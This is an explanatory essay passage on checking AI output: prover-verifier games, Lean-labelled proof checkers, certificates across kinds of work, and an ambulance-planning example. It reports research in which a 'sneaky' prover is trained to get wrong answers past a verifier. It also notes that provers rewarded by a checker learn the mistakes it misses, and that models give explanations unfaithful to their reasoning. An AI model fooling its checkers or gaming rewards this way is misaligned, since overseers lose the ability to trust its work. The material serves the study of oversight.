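For ordinary prose, the checker is usually another AI model, and no theorem shows that it is sound. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such a checker more reliable by training it against an opponent. They used school-level mathematics problems and three kinds of model:

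- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions. Over several rounds, it became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Users might gladly accept it for a medical dose calculation, but a company choosing between two AI systems may prefer the more accurate one.

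Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, train a checker of ordinary prose with Lean's help:

1. An AI model writes each step of a proof in English and in Lean, without seeing Lean's response. If it saw the response, it would repair the mistakes that the checker needs to learn from.
2. Lean checks the steps in order. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.
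3. A second AI call tries to separate mathematical mistakes from failures that concern only the Lean code, and the researchers remove proofs that failed for the second reason.
4. A small model learns to predict the labels from the English text alone.

This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and needed no human labels. On 200 new proofs, the trained checker labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, up from 48.2% before training. The same model reached 60.3% when trained instead on a well-known set of human labels. Training a model to solve problems made it much better at finding answers but no better at judging these proofs.

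The checker does not inherit Lean's soundness. It still mislabels at least one step in a quarter of the proofs, and some of its training labels are wrong. An AI judge audited 30 steps labeled wrong from each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each group. When the checker chose among 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

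Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such checkers to reward provers during training. The provers would then learn which mistakes the checker misses. Adding a sneaky prover might reduce this problem, but only for the tricks it finds. They also cite later work by Ananthula and Kumarappan, who found that a verifier's verdict can depend on an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. This is a problem for someone who reads the explanations to decide whether to trust the model elsewhere, though it matters little to a user who wants to check one proof.

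### How far different kinds of work convert

| Kind of work | What certificates can cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The truth of a formal statement | Whether it is the intended statement, and why it matters |
| Bounded software, such as a file compressor | Behaviour on every input that the contract allows | Whether the contract and the surrounding system are right |
| Data analysis | That the figures follow from named data by a stated method | Whether the data and the method suit the question |
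| Empirical research | The calculations, and whether the team followed its plan | Whether the experiment supports the claim |
| Strategy | Costs, schedules and consistency under stated assumptions | What other people will do, and which goals to pursue |
| Prose | Quotations, dates and cross-references | Whether the text is fair, clear and useful |

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all four premises, and its main obstacle is the effort needed to find hard proofs. Bounded software comes next if its specification is good. In data analysis, a program can rerun every calculation, but no formal rule shows that a survey asked the right people. For strategy and prose, usually nobody can write a specification that captures what the user wants, so making proofs easier to find would help little.

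Whether AI output can be put into a locally checkable form depends more on the specific task than on whether the output is called strategy or software. A delivery route is a strategy, and an AI system can certify that it visits every customer on time under given travel times. A program that should make a website "feel friendly" is software, but its most important requirement has no formal specification.

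### One report, claim by claim

Most reports combine several of these kinds of work. Suppose a county with 40 districts asks an AI system how many ambulance stations it needs. The system considers 25 possible sites and writes a 90-page report that recommends three stations. According to the report, ambulances from three stations can reach every district within eight minutes, but two stations are not enough.

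| Claim | Certificate | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis includes every emergency call from last year | A list of call numbers that the county compares with its own log | Whether last year was typical |
| The travel times are right | A program that recalculates them from a road map and a table of speeds | Whether ambulances reach those speeds in traffic |
| Three stations are enough | A station within eight minutes for each of the 40 districts | What happens when an ambulance is already out |
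| Two stations are not enough | Three districts such that no site can reach more than one of them in time | Whether the report overlooked a possible site |
| Calls will rise by 10% | A calculation that extends the trend of the past five years | Whether the trend will continue |
| The county should build three stations | None | Whether eight minutes is the right target and worth the cost |

The certificate for "two stations are not enough" saves the most work. Instead of considering all 300 pairs of sites, a checker compares each of the 25 sites with the three districts the certificate names. If no site reaches more than one of those districts in time, two stations cannot reach all three in time. Two stations can also be too few when no three such districts exist. The AI system can then give a longer certificate that names, for each of the 300 pairs, a district that neither site reaches in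 time.

A program can check the middle column, so a reviewer can spend her time on the right column. She should start with the ambulance speeds, because the claims about two and three stations both depend on them. If ambulances are slower at rush hour than assumed, three stations may be too few even though every certificate passes. The number of certified claims is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the recommendation is.

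### Preferring what is easy to check

The eight-minute target also shows how certificates can distort a decision. Crews from a station may reach the centre of every district in eight minutes while people on outlying farms wait half an hour. If the county rewards plans for certified coverage, an AI system will produce plans that cover district centres very well. Officials may also prefer those plans because they are easier to defend at a public meeting than a judgement about what the farms deserve.

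The same thing can happen in research. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians might consider that the definitive result about the original conjecture. A laboratory that trained its models only on accepted Lean proofs would not directly reward either kind of work.

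People can pay experts to judge the work instead. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI solutions written in ordinary language. The referees assessed novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof. Their verdicts covered more of what mathematicians value but were subjective, and the organisers would have to repeat the review for every new AI system. A Lean check costs very little to repeat, so anyone with a limited budget will be tempted to use it even where it measures the wrong thing.

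The risk is smaller if people choose their goals before they ask what an AI system can certify. Ammann's programme includes research on how the people affected by a system can deliberate about acceptable risks and help write its specification. Before asking for a plan for the ambulance stations, the county could ask residents, including those on the farms, how long anyone should have to wait. Some of their answers may fit into a specification, such as a limit of 20 minutes for every house, but questions such as how much the county should spend to save one more life will still need a vote.
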